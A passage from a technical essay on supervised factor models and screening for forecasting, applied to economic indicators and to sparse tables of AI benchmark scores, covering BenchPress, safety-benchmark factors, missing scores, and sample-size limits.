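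Hounyo and Li combine the two ideas by scaling the indicators first and then applying iterated selection. They simulated quarterly targets and monthly indicators. Every scenario had three factors, one of which was strong but irrelevant to the target. In the first scenario, which had 200 indicators, the other two factors were both strong and relevant. In the second, both were still relevant but one was weak, with substantial loadings on only about 5% of the 2,000 indicators. In the third, the weak factor was the only relevant one, as in the ten-indicator example but on a much larger scale.

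They used the first two thirds of each sample for training and the last third for testing. They used cross-validation to choose the number of factors, from one to five, and the number of indicators to select. These are the mean squared errors of forecasts one quarter ahead with 30 quarters of data, averaged over 1,000 samples.

| Relevant factors | Factors known | PCR | PLS | Scaled PCA | Iterated selection | Scaling and selection |
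|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong | 0.681 | 0.972 | 1.020 | 0.920 | 0.779 | 0.765 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.687 | 0.955 | 0.933 | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.783 |
| One weak | 0.770 | 1.005 | 1.012 | 0.905 | 0.862 | 0.794 |

Scaling and selection each beat PCR, and combining them beat it by more, but PLS did no better than PCR overall. Hounyo and Li attribute PLS's result to overfitting, because it uses the target directly to weight many indicators.

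Two of these results are odd, though. In the first scenario, PCR's error was 43% higher than that of the regression with known factors. The two should have been fairly close, because every factor in that scenario is strong and three principal components should recover them almost perfectly. With 60 quarters instead of 30, errors rose in every scenario for iterated selection, with or without scaling, and for the regression with known factors, although errors on new data should normally fall when there are more rows to learn from. Factor strength therefore probably doesn't explain all of the differences, and I would not rely on their exact size.

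### Weak factors in real data

Hounyo and Li then forecast US targets with 1,555 monthly series. Of these, 126 come from the database Herculano and Montoya-Blandón used, and the other 1,429 are returns on stock portfolios from eleven countries or regions. They fitted the models to rolling windows of 60 quarters and forecast the period from late 2011 to the end of 2024. The next table shows errors relative to a regression on the target's own past values, so numbers below 1 are improvements.

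| Target | Quarters ahead | PCR | PLS | Scaled PCA | Iterated selection | Scaling and selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1 | 0.987 | 1.062 | 0.792 | 0.954 | 0.830 |
| | 4 | 0.965 | 1.062 | 0.763 | 0.868 | 0.623 |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.943 | 1.086 | 0.762 | 0.780 | 0.603 |
| | 4 | 0.957 | 1.163 | 0.890 | 0.855 | 0.812 |
| Industrial production growth | 1 | 1.016 | 1.057 | 0.907 | 0.994 | 0.922 |
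| | 4 | 0.943 | 1.037 | 0.704 | 0.907 | 0.680 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 0.966 | 0.987 | 0.838 | 0.882 | 0.842 |
| | 4 | 0.861 | 0.761 | 0.654 | 0.771 | 0.588 |

Including the horizons of two and eight quarters, these four targets give 16 comparisons. Scaled PCA, iterated selection and their combination beat PCR in all 16, the combination by 9% to 36%. PLS did worse than PCR in 13 and was better, by 12% to 20%, only at the three longer horizons for unemployment.

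These gains are far larger than PTFA's gains over PCR. The comparison is imperfect because the methods and periods differ, but the indicators may explain the gap. About 92% of Hounyo and Li's series are stock returns, which probably dominate the leading principal components even when they contain little information about inflation or unemployment. In the smaller database, most series describe the US economy, and seven components can capture much of the relevant information. A forecaster who knows the subject might get some of the same benefit by leaving out most of the stock returns, much as Boivin and Ng got better forecasts from a relevant subset of series.

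The test period has only 53 quarters and includes the pandemic, when a few extreme quarters could account for much of the squared error in GDP and unemployment. Hounyo and Li also used revised data, which forecasters did not have at the time. Both problems affect all the methods, but the extreme quarters can easily change their ranking.

Screening can also work when each observation is a table, such as a set of economic variables for many countries. *Supervised Factor-Augmented Matrix Regression with Weak Factors* (Hou, Gao and Tsay, 2026) studies factors that affect only some of the countries and some of the variables. If a factor affects 10 of 100 countries and 10 of 100 variables, only 1% of the table's entries contain any signal from it. When a factor affects few countries, its loadings on the variables are also harder to estimate, and vice versa.

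Hou and colleagues' method first uses the target to select countries, then recomputes the variables' scores using only those countries, and finally extracts factors from the smaller table. The order can also be reversed. They prove that, in large samples and under certain conditions, the method selects exactly the right rows and columns, so a factor that was weak in the full table becomes strong in the selected part. The main condition is that the relevant rows and columns have a detectable association with the target. They report substantial improvements in simulations with weak signals.

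### When selection is likely to work

In these experiments, using the target helped most when the relevant factor affected a small share of a large set of indicators, but enough of them for their noise to average out. It helped little when a moderate number of principal components already captured the relevant factors. How a method used the target also mattered, since PLS often forecast less accurately than PCR on the same data where screening and scaling did well.

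All of these methods need enough rows to distinguish real covariances from chance ones. Suppose a table has 133 independent indicators that are unrelated to the target. With 20 rows, the largest of their sample correlations with the target will typically be about 0.6 in absolute value. Each B indicator in the ten-indicator example has a true correlation of only 0.56 with the target, so screening could easily select a useless column instead. With 84 rows, the largest chance correlation typically falls to about 0.3, and indicators as good as those of B would usually rank above the useless ones.

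Screening on all the rows before cross-validation would hide this problem. The useless columns that pass the screen have chance correlations with the target in the held-out rows too, so they would appear to predict those rows. To estimate out-of-sample error without this bias, a forecaster has to repeat the screening or scaling within each training set.

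## How much AI benchmark scores reveal about one another

Public AI evaluation scores form a much smaller and emptier table than the economic data in those experiments. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards up to May 2026. Their raw table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of the cells filled. They merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight, which left the table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Seventy of these benchmarks test tool use, mathematics or coding, and only one is labeled "safety".

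BenchPress uses this table to predict a model's missing scores from its known scores. There is no separate outcome, so any benchmark can be the target, with all the others as indicators.

### Evidence for two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the table as approximately rank 2, meaning that two factors account for most of it. Their first argument uses matrix completion, which fills the gaps in a table by assuming that a few factors generated it. They hid some known scores, predicted them with different numbers of factors, and found that two gave the lowest error. When they removed the 17 newest models from the training data and predicted each one separately, two factors were still best on the scale BenchPress uses. On the raw scale, one, two and three factors did about equally well.

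The second argument uses parts of the table with no missing scores. Two principal components explain 97.6% of the variance for 42 models scored on the same four benchmarks, and 95.9% for six models scored on the same 13. The 95.9% figure is less impressive than it looks, because six centred rows allow only five components, and two would explain roughly two thirds of the variance even in pure noise.

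Neither argument rules out further factors. The first shows how many factors the available scores can support for predicting a typical benchmark. A third factor that affects only three benchmarks could be real and still raise the median error, because estimating it adds noise to the predictions for the other 130.

The first factor looks like general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign, and it ranks the strongest recent models at the top and small or old ones at the bottom. The second factor separates long-context and coding benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics. These loadings come from the completed table, in which the kind of model BenchPress uses filled three quarters of the cells. Using only the recorded scores as a check, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlate positively with the first factor.

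Zeng and Papailiopoulos also matched each benchmark with the one it correlated with most strongly, and the median of these correlations was 0.97. This is very weak evidence that the benchmarks are related, because a pair needed only five models in common. With five models, the best match among 131 columns of random noise would typically reach about 0.97 too. They warn about this themselves, citing a correlation of 0.99, based on five models, between a test of professional work and a test of web search.

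### How BenchPress fills a gap

BenchPress starts with the logit transform, which replaces a percentage score s with

log(s / (100 − s)).

The transform stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 on the new scale, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. This larger increase is appropriate if the second improvement, which halves the number of failures, reflects a larger gain in ability. The transform also keeps predictions between 0 and 100 when BenchPress converts them back. BenchPress leaves the few scores that are not percentages, such as chess-style Elo ratings, unchanged.

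The remaining steps are:

1. Standardize each benchmark using its recorded scores.
2. Compute each model's offset, which is the average of its standardized scores.
3. Subtract the offsets and fit two factors to what is left.
4. Add the offset and the two-factor term for each missing cell, then undo the standardization and the logit transform.

Suppose a benchmark has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on the logit scale. If a model has an offset of 0.6 and a two-factor term of 0.3, its predicted logit is 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.58, which corresponds to a score of 83%.

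Step 3 uses alternating least squares. Each model m has two factor values uₘ and each benchmark has two loadings. With the loadings fixed, the factor values for a model are

uₘ = (VₘᵀVₘ + λI)⁻¹ Vₘᵀrₘ,

where Vₘ holds the loadings of the benchmarks that the model has taken, rₘ holds its scores after subtracting the offset, and λ = 0.1 is a penalty on large values. The algorithm then fixes the factor values, updates the loadings in the same way, and repeats. BenchPress averages the results from ten random starting points.

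The formula has the same form as PTFA's exact factor estimate for an incomplete row with no outcome, with λ replacing the noise variance σx². BenchPress is therefore closely related to probabilistic PLS without a target. Unlike expectation-maximization, it does not account for uncertainty in the factor values when it updates the loadings.

The offset acts as an extra factor with the same loading on every benchmark, so BenchPress effectively has three factors. The offset alone can make a strong model look average if the model was tested only on benchmarks that other strong models were tested on. The two-factor term has to correct for this.

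### How accurate the predictions are

In the main test, BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's mean. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time. But its 90% prediction intervals are typically 27 points wide. The predictions are good enough to decide which evaluations to run first, but often too uncertain to replace an evaluation.

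Zeng and Papailiopoulos then looked for a small set of benchmarks that could predict scores on the rest. The best five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for five cheaper benchmarks. Because they chose the benchmarks using the same scores they tested the predictions on, the error would probably be higher on a new table of scores.

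A more realistic test used 27 models released between early 2025 and the release of GPT-5.1. BenchPress predicted each model's scores using only data from the 23 to 59 older models and some of the new model's other scores. The median error was 9.20 points when it had one of those scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

These figures and those for the five-benchmark sets are too low, because the scores revealed to BenchPress count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores in the table, so with ten revealed, its median error is roughly the smallest of the remaining errors, which is why it is only 0.5 points. The problem matters least for the three models with more than 60 scores. Their median errors were 4.7 to 7.0 points with five scores revealed and 4.2 to 5.7 with ten. A few scores are therefore still informative, but the improvement from five to ten is much smaller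 than in the headline figures.

Information from outside the score table can improve predictions more than a better algorithm can. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave the language model GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict a hidden score. Its median error was 4.70 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.50 points with them. Some of that gain may come from memorized published scores.

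### Predictors built for one target

BenchPress uses the same factors for every benchmark, whereas a supervised method such as PLS would build different factors for each target. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not include PLS among the twelve methods they compared, but two of those methods are similar enough to PLS to be informative.

One method, observational scaling laws, was introduced by Ruan and colleagues in 2024. It runs PCA on a fixed panel of standard benchmarks, then fits a separate curve from the leading components to each target. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had to fill in many missing scores in their table before they could apply it, and they tried two ways of doing so. The other method is a regression they call BenchReg. For each target, it selects up to seven benchmarks that predict the target well, fits a separate regression on each, and averages the predictions, weighted by each regression's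 R-squared.

| Method | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| BenchPress | 4.63 |
| BenchReg, for the 84% of cells it can predict | 4.64 |
| Observational scaling laws, using the eight best-covered benchmarks | 5.94 |
| Observational scaling laws, after filling the whole table | 12.17 |

Observational scaling laws use the target only in the final regression, so the method is essentially PCR with a nonlinear link, and its result is not really evidence against supervision. The method was also designed for tables with less than 5% of scores missing, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos think it is better suited to predicting the scores of a model much stronger than any in the table.

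BenchReg is a better test because it uses the target to choose and weight the indicators. If rⱼ is the correlation between standardized indicator j and the target, each regression has slope rⱼ and weight rⱼ², so the forecast is

Σ rⱼ³xⱼ / Σ rⱼ².

One-component PLS weights each indicator by rⱼ, so BenchReg is roughly PLS with screening and more emphasis on the best indicators. In the ten-indicator example with population correlations, BenchReg would use only x₉ and x₁₀ and reach an R-squared of 0.37, almost the same as with PLS.

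On real scores, though, using the target this way did not improve on BenchPress. BenchReg also skips cells when too few models have scores on both benchmarks, and those cells are probably harder to predict than average. In an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the error was 4.49 points for BenchReg, which again skipped many cells, and 4.43 for BenchPress. The comparison covers benchmarks that resemble many others in the table, where general factors should do best, so the result might differ for an outcome in real use.

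### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Earlier studies also found that a few factors explain most differences between models' scores, but they disagreed on how many. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models' scores on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac reported that one factor explained 85% of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks.

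Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a much larger table of 4,395 models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. The analysis indicated five factors, but one accounted for 72% of the variance they explained. This factor rose with parameter count, so Kearns argues that it mostly represents model size. In a version that included size as a variable and used a logit-like transform, the two largest factors had shares of 41% and 36%.

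Kearns concludes that the dominant factor disappears because size is included, but the transform probably explains most of the change. The same transform without the size variable gave nearly the same result, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Rotating the factors can also move variance from one to another without affecting the fit. The largest factor's share is therefore a poor guide to how many factors a forecaster should keep.

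Kearns also tested whether factors from 18 tasks could predict the remaining one, fitting the regressions on the 80% of models with the lowest scores on that task and predicting the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the factor model with size and 1.47 for PCA, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the difference came from one task. Both did much better than size alone, which had an error of 3.56.

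Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They prefer factor analysis to PCA because it separates what tasks share from what is specific to each one. As a check, they compared the average of each model's eight factor scores with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For 13 models, the rank correlation was 0.73, against 0.28 for the average of the principal components. The plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86. Extracting eight factors and weighting them equally therefore lost information useful for predicting a target as general as overall human preference.

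Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, used model size and training data to predict the factors themselves. In their model, each skill depends on the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t (pieces of text) as

skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t).

Of the coefficients, only the constant α differs between model families. A benchmark score is then a function of a weighted sum of the skills. This lets researchers use smaller models to predict the scores of a large model from the same family before it is trained.

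From 12 benchmarks, they found three skills that they named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. They then used these skills to predict other targets, such as a coding test, for which reasoning was by far the most important skill. This two-step method again finds the skills without looking at the new target.

Such a method can easily lose a minor factor like instruction following, which is measured mainly by one benchmark, IFEval, that checks whether answers obey explicit rules. With two skills instead of three, instruction following merges with the others, and the interpretation also fails with four.

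### What a dominant factor means for supervised methods

A simple example shows when using the target to extract factors could help. Suppose 100 standardized benchmarks all load 0.8 on general capability, G, and two of them also load 0.5 on an unrelated minor factor, M. The target is 0.7 times either G or M, plus enough noise to give it a variance of 1. With unlimited rows, the R-squared values are as follows.

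| Target depends on | One principal component | One PLS component | Two components of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (G) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Minor factor (M) | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

If the target depends on G, supervision adds nothing. All the benchmarks then have the same covariance with the target, so the first PLS component is their average, which is almost exactly the first principal component.

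If the target depends on M, the first PLS component puts all its weight on the two relevant benchmarks. But about two thirds of the variance in their sum comes from G, so PLS needs a second component to remove G's contribution.

Both methods have trouble with 84 rows. M has an eigenvalue of 0.61, below the roughly 0.75 that PCA needs to detect a factor in a table of this shape. The second sample component would therefore be mostly noise, and PCR would miss M.

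The first PLS component would miss it too. In 84 rows, G and the target typically have a chance correlation of about 0.11, positive or negative, which gives every benchmark a false covariance with the target of about 0.09. A hundred of these together outweigh the two real covariances of 0.35, so the component mostly measures G and predicts almost nothing.

The forecaster can avoid this by first regressing the average score out of the target and every benchmark. One PLS component then has a squared correlation with the target of about 0.20 in new rows, half the maximum possible. A second ordinary PLS component would perform roughly as well, because deflation removes most of G after the first component. So supervision can help with AI scores when the outcome depends on something that few benchmarks measure, but only after the method has accounted for general capability.

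### How safety benchmarks load

Safety outcomes are the obvious candidates for such a minor factor, although some safety benchmarks measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) proposed checking for this by correlating each safety benchmark with the first principal component of a set of capability benchmarks. A high correlation suggests that the safety benchmark mostly measures capability.

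In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and compared how they ranked the models. Capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as those for the same concept. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, even when they were supposed to measure the same concept.

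A benchmark's label is a poor basis for choosing indicators. BBQ tests for social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues similarly found that BBQ loaded mainly on a factor for drawing short logical inferences. Desai and colleagues also found that some benchmarks agreed because they shared a format, such as multiple choice. A factor can thus reflect how people test models as well as what the models can do.

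The clearest evidence for several safety factors comes from Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They estimated an ability score for each model on each of eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

They call the first factor refusal strictness. Three benchmarks of harmful requests load on it in one direction, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, loads in the other. OR-Bench-Hard scores had correlations of about −0.7 with two of the other three benchmarks. Averaging all four into one safety score would partly cancel the factor out, whereas PLS could give OR-Bench-Hard a weight of opposite sign to the others. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with the second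 factor, truthfulness, but had a correlation of 0.65 with the third, which they call contextual harm.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), which used answers to individual questions, also found a separate factor for truthfulness. The questions that defined it came mostly from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. But the estimates for individual models were very uncertain. On each of the three factors, any of the top five models could plausibly have ranked first, and many of their ranges of possible ranks spanned dozens or even hundreds of places.

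These results suggest that an outcome such as how often a model refuses legitimate requests could depend on a factor that general capability does not capture. A supervised method can find such a factor only if several indicators measure it. The table behind BenchPress is of little use for this. Its only column labelled "safety" has one of the lowest loadings on the first factor, and its strongest correlation with another benchmark, a coding test, is only 0.62. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that every other benchmark had a stronger best match.

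## Too few models and too many missing scores

Even when several benchmarks measure the factor behind an outcome, a supervised method has to identify those benchmarks using only the models that have a recorded outcome. If there are few such models, chance correlations can lead the method to give weight to the wrong benchmarks.

### What one chance correlation does

In the ten-indicator example, the nuisance factor A has no relation to the target. But the sample correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.22 for 20 rows. Suppose A and the target happen to have a correlation of 0.22 in the available rows, and every other sample covariance is exactly right. Each A indicator then has covariance 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.176 with the target, compared with 0.56 for each B indicator, so the first PLS component is proportional to

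0.176 (x₁ + … + x₈) + 0.56 (x₉ + x₁₀).

The weights on A are less than a third of those on B, but there are eight and they all have the same sign. Since the A indicators rise and fall together, these small errors add up instead of cancelling. The A part of the component has variance 1.36 and the B part has 1.03, so more than half of the component's variance is irrelevant to the target. The component's covariance with the target in new rows is still 0.627, which gives an R-squared of 0.627² / 2.39 = 0.16, down from 0.38.

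The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, each time with a chance correlation of one standard error.

| Rows | Chance correlation of A with the target | R-squared in the fitted rows | R-squared in new rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The fit in the available rows hardly changes, so checking it would not reveal the problem. A chance correlation of 0.22 is common, since about a third of samples with 20 rows have a larger one, positive or negative. If the chance correlation is 0.44, R-squared in new rows falls to 0.06.

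Adding a second component removes most of the extra error, because the regression can then weight A and B separately. With 20 rows and a correlation of 0.22, the out-of-sample error falls from 0.86 with one component to 0.66 with two.

These figures ignore each indicator's own sampling noise. In this example, that noise would add only about 10% to the variance of the A part. But the second component would also partly fit the noise, so adding it would help less than these figures suggest. In a table with many unrelated columns, the indicators' noise would be the main problem.

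### Rows per variable

Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* and found the same drift towards the dominant factor. They studied PLS-SVD and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which maximizes the correlation between two blocks of variables instead of their covariance. They generated data with a known association between the blocks, drew samples of different sizes, and compared the estimated weights with the true ones.

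In small samples, both methods overestimated the strength of the association in the fitted rows, and cross-validation underestimated it by a similar amount. PLS weights were also strongly biased towards the first principal component, while CCA weights were not. Because of this shared bias, PLS weights from independent small samples often agreed quite well with each other while being far from the true weights. A forecaster who refits PLS on resampled rows and gets similar weights each time therefore cannot conclude from this that the weights are right.

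A typical study of brain scans and behavior has about five rows per variable, which Helmer and colleagues found too few for stable results. They examined two real datasets and found that the one with about 1,000 people was too small and the one with 20,000 was large enough. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table has only 0.6 rows per variable and would need about 670 models to reach even five.

For PLS, the errors depended more closely on the number of rows divided by the 1.5 power of the number of variables. If that rule extends to larger tables, a table with 134 variables needs about 24 times as many rows as one with 16, not 8 times as many. The rule may be too pessimistic for benchmarks, since a table needs far fewer rows when most of its variables measure the relevant factor.

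Studies of real brain data show the same pattern. *Static and dynamic fMRI-derived functional connectomes represent largely similar information* reports PLS correlations between brain connectivity and behavior of 0.15 to 0.20 in the training sample, but only 0 to 0.05 in the test sample. The behavioral component was again very close to the first principal component. More rows don't always help enough. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* used data on more than 9,000 children, and the first PLS component was stable when the other block held cognitive test scores, but not consistently so when it held ratings of behavioral problems.

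### Learning curves for AI models

The most direct evidence on sample size for AI models comes from Ok, Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*. They used ridge regression to predict a model's score on one vision-language benchmark from its scores on 13 or 14 others, and varied the number of models in the training set. The table gives the average absolute error on the remaining models, in percentage points, over 30 random splits.

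| Target benchmark | 1 model | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMT-Bench | 11.4 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| BLINK | 11.9 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| ScienceQA | 16.8 | 11.7 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| TextVQA | 21.1 | 16.9 | 12.3 | 10.2 | – |

With one training model, the regression can only predict that model's score for every other model, so the error in the first column is the average gap between the scores of two random models. If the scores are roughly normal, always guessing the true mean would reduce this error by a factor of √2, to about 8 points for MMT-Bench and 15 for TextVQA. Compared with that guess, the regression's error is about 3 points lower on both benchmarks with 16 training models, and 4 to 5 points lower with 64.

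So a few dozen models can be enough for a useful forecast, but this was an easy setting. There were few indicators, and each target was another benchmark of the same general kind. The splits were also random, so most test models probably had closely related models in the training set.

At the other extreme, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, predicted human ratings from about 150 benchmark scores using only four models, the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. The ratings came from more than 2,000 people, who compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on over 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. For each type of rating, the researchers fitted a regression to three models and used it to predict the fourth model's ratings. The predictions were generally close to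 the actual ratings, but the researchers caution against overinterpreting this result.

Four rows of data provide very little evidence about which benchmarks matter. With four rows of normal data, the sample correlation between two unrelated variables is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so about 16 of 160 benchmarks unrelated to a given rating would have a correlation with it above 0.9 in absolute value. The four models also differ mainly in size, so anything that improves steadily with size will predict anything else that does.

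They also report that the correlations between benchmarks and ratings have three underlying dimensions. But four rows have only three dimensions left after subtracting the mean, so the data could not have shown a fourth.

### Models without outcomes

Unlike ordinary PLS, PPLS can also use rows without outcomes. Zheng and Song (2018), in *Semisupervised learning for probabilistic partial least squares regression model*, developed this approach for factories, where sensors record temperature, pressure and flow all the time but product quality is slow to measure. Their expectation-maximization algorithm fits PPLS to rows with and without quality measurements.

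In the ten-indicator example, suppose 20 models have outcomes and another 64 have only benchmark scores. By the limiting formula used earlier, the squared overlap between B's true component and its estimate is 0.84 with 20 models and 0.96 with all 84. If the indicators' loadings were known exactly, the forecaster would only have to regress the target on two factors, with an expected error of 0.69. The 64 extra models can bring the expected error close to 0.69 but not below it, because the forecaster can learn that the target depends on B and not on A only from the 20 models with outcomes.

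Some evidence from industry suggests that this works. *Semi-supervised Robust Probabilistic Partial Least Squares Model* reports that including the rows without outcomes gave better results than discarding them for monitoring a simulated chemical plant. According to the review *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025), a Bayesian, semi-supervised version of probabilistic PCR clearly beat plain PLS on two industrial datasets. That comparison changed several things at once, so the extra rows may not explain the whole gain. The winning method was also a form of PCR, and a forecaster can get much of the same benefit from ordinary PCR by running PCA on all 84 models and fitting the regression on the 20 with outcomes.

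Rows without outcomes can also make forecasts worse, for example when the model has too few factors. These rows add to the likelihood of the indicators but not of the target, so they push the fit further toward factors that explain the indicators. With one factor and complete data, the target's part of the likelihood had to count nine times for the fit to select B over A. If only 20 of 84 rows have outcomes, it has to count 38 times.

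The extra rows can also come from models that behave differently. Suppose the 64 models without outcomes are older and all perform near chance level on the two B benchmarks, so the differences between their scores are noise. If the forecaster standardizes the old and new models separately and then pools them, the correlation between x₉ and x₁₀ drops from 0.64 to 0.15. With 84 rows, that is barely distinguishable from zero, and the fitted model may miss B altogether, even though the 20 newer models alone would have shown B clearly. It's worth fitting the loadings with and without the older models, and dropping those models if the loadings change a lot.

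### Shrinking the loadings

A Bayesian model can also use a prior to pull uncertain loadings towards zero. If each loading has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², the update for indicator j becomes

pⱼ = [Σᵢ (Ωᵢ + mᵢmᵢᵀ) + (σx²/τ²) I]⁻¹ Σᵢ mᵢxᵢⱼ.

The only change is the τ² term, which has the same effect as adding σx²/τ² rows in which the indicator is exactly average. With τ = 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.36, the prior is equivalent to about 1.4 rows. This matters for a benchmark with eight scores but not for one with 80.

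The same prior on the target's loadings has about as much influence as two rows of data. With 20 outcomes, it shrinks a true loading of 0.7 on B to about 0.64 and a chance loading of 0.22 on A to about 0.20. This stabilizes the estimates but does little to separate real effects from chance ones. Priors that favor sparse loadings would help more because they shrink small values more than large ones, but they would also remove real effects as small as the chance ones. Herculano and Montoya-Blandón mention shrinkage priors as a possible extension of PTFA, but the published algorithm does not include them.

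### When most scores are missing

Herculano and Montoya-Blandón tested PTFA on incomplete data by deleting random entries from simulated tables of 200 rows and 10 indicators. They compared filling each gap once with a fixed value to updating the filled-in values in every iteration of the algorithm. Over 100 repetitions, PLS never reached a high R-squared on the filled-in data. PTFA with repeated updates kept working until close to 50% of the indicator scores were missing. As in their other simulations, R-squared may be higher because the fitted values contain the recorded outcomes.

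Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table is 77% empty, well past that point, but the percentage alone is a poor guide. The next table compares the two cases, treating the gaps in both as random.

| | PTFA simulation with 50% missing | AI benchmark table |
|---|---|---|
| Scores per row | 5 | 31 |
| Scores per indicator | 100 | 20 |
| Rows with scores on both of two given indicators | 50 | 5 |

A typical AI model has more than enough scores to estimate two or three factors if the loadings are known. The loadings are harder to estimate, because a typical benchmark has only 20 scores and shares about five models with another benchmark. The exact missing-data updates can still link two benchmarks through a third, but each link adds uncertainty.

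The gaps in real tables are not random, though. Some are harmless because they depend on when a model was released, not on how well it would have done. For example, the benchmark may not have existed yet. Other scores are missing because someone saw them and chose not to publish them. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, cites an audit of Chatbot Arena that found providers testing dozens of private variants and publishing the best. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), citing work by Singh and colleagues, says that OpenAI, Meta and Google tested multiple variants. If 20 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the best score will be too high by 1.9 standard deviations on average.

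Hiding bad results also biases forecasts for models with missing scores. Suppose developers publish each of the scores x₉ and x₁₀ only when it is above average, and a forecaster knows each benchmark's true average. If a model is missing both scores, both must have been below average, so its expected outcome is 0.62 standard deviations below the mean. The missing-data formulas forecast an average outcome instead.

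More data of the same kind would not remove this error. A forecaster could include an indicator for whether the developer published each score, but that would add as many as 133 columns to a dataset of only 84 models. Running the missing benchmarks on a small random sample of models is more informative, because it shows directly whether the missing scores tend to be low.

### Choosing the number of factors

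With so little data, the number of factors k can matter as much as the method. Herculano and Montoya-Blandón do not derive a rule for choosing k in PTFA, but suggest cross-validation or comparing a range of values.

PTFA has to include every nuisance factor that is more prominent than the relevant one, and these extra factors raise the expected error when outcomes are scarce. In the ten-indicator example with 20 outcomes, adding three more irrelevant factors to a two-factor model raises the expected error from 0.69 to 0.84, even if the forecaster knows all the factors' loadings on the indicators. With eight factors, the expected error is 1.07, which is worse than guessing the mean. Benchmarks with few scores are another limit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept benchmarks with as few as eight scores, which leaves fewer than three scores per loading in a three-factor model.

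Cross-validation on 20 rows can detect only large differences. In the PLS example above, going from one component to two reduced the error from 0.86 to 0.66. Even on 20 new rows, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.13. Smaller improvements will often be indistinguishable from noise, so a sensible choice is the smallest k whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

The chosen k has the lowest error partly by luck, so its error is too optimistic an estimate of future performance. To avoid this, a forecaster can hold out some rows, choose k by cross-validation within the remaining rows, and measure the error only on the rows held out at the start. The forecaster then repeats the procedure with different rows held out.

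### Holding out whole families

Those held-out rows should not be chosen at random. Many AI models are closely related because they share a base model, training data or developer, so a random split puts related models in both the training and held-out sets.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the benchmark scores identify a model's family but contain no other information about its outcome, and that the outcomes of two models in the same family have a correlation of 0.9. A method that identifies the family and predicts from the outcome of another model in that family would have an R-squared of 0.81 in a random split, but 0 for a new family. Random splits would also favor too many factors, because a factor that only identifies one family would appear to improve the forecasts.

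*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes each model by the probabilities it assigns to 10,000 texts and uses ridge regression to predict benchmark scores from them. In five-fold cross-validation on 996 models, the predicted average over six benchmarks correlated at 0.976 with the actual average. But the paper warns that prediction may have been easier because some models in the test set were very similar to models in the training set. For example, the model closest to Meta's Llama 3 8B came from another uploader and assigned almost identical probabilities to the texts.

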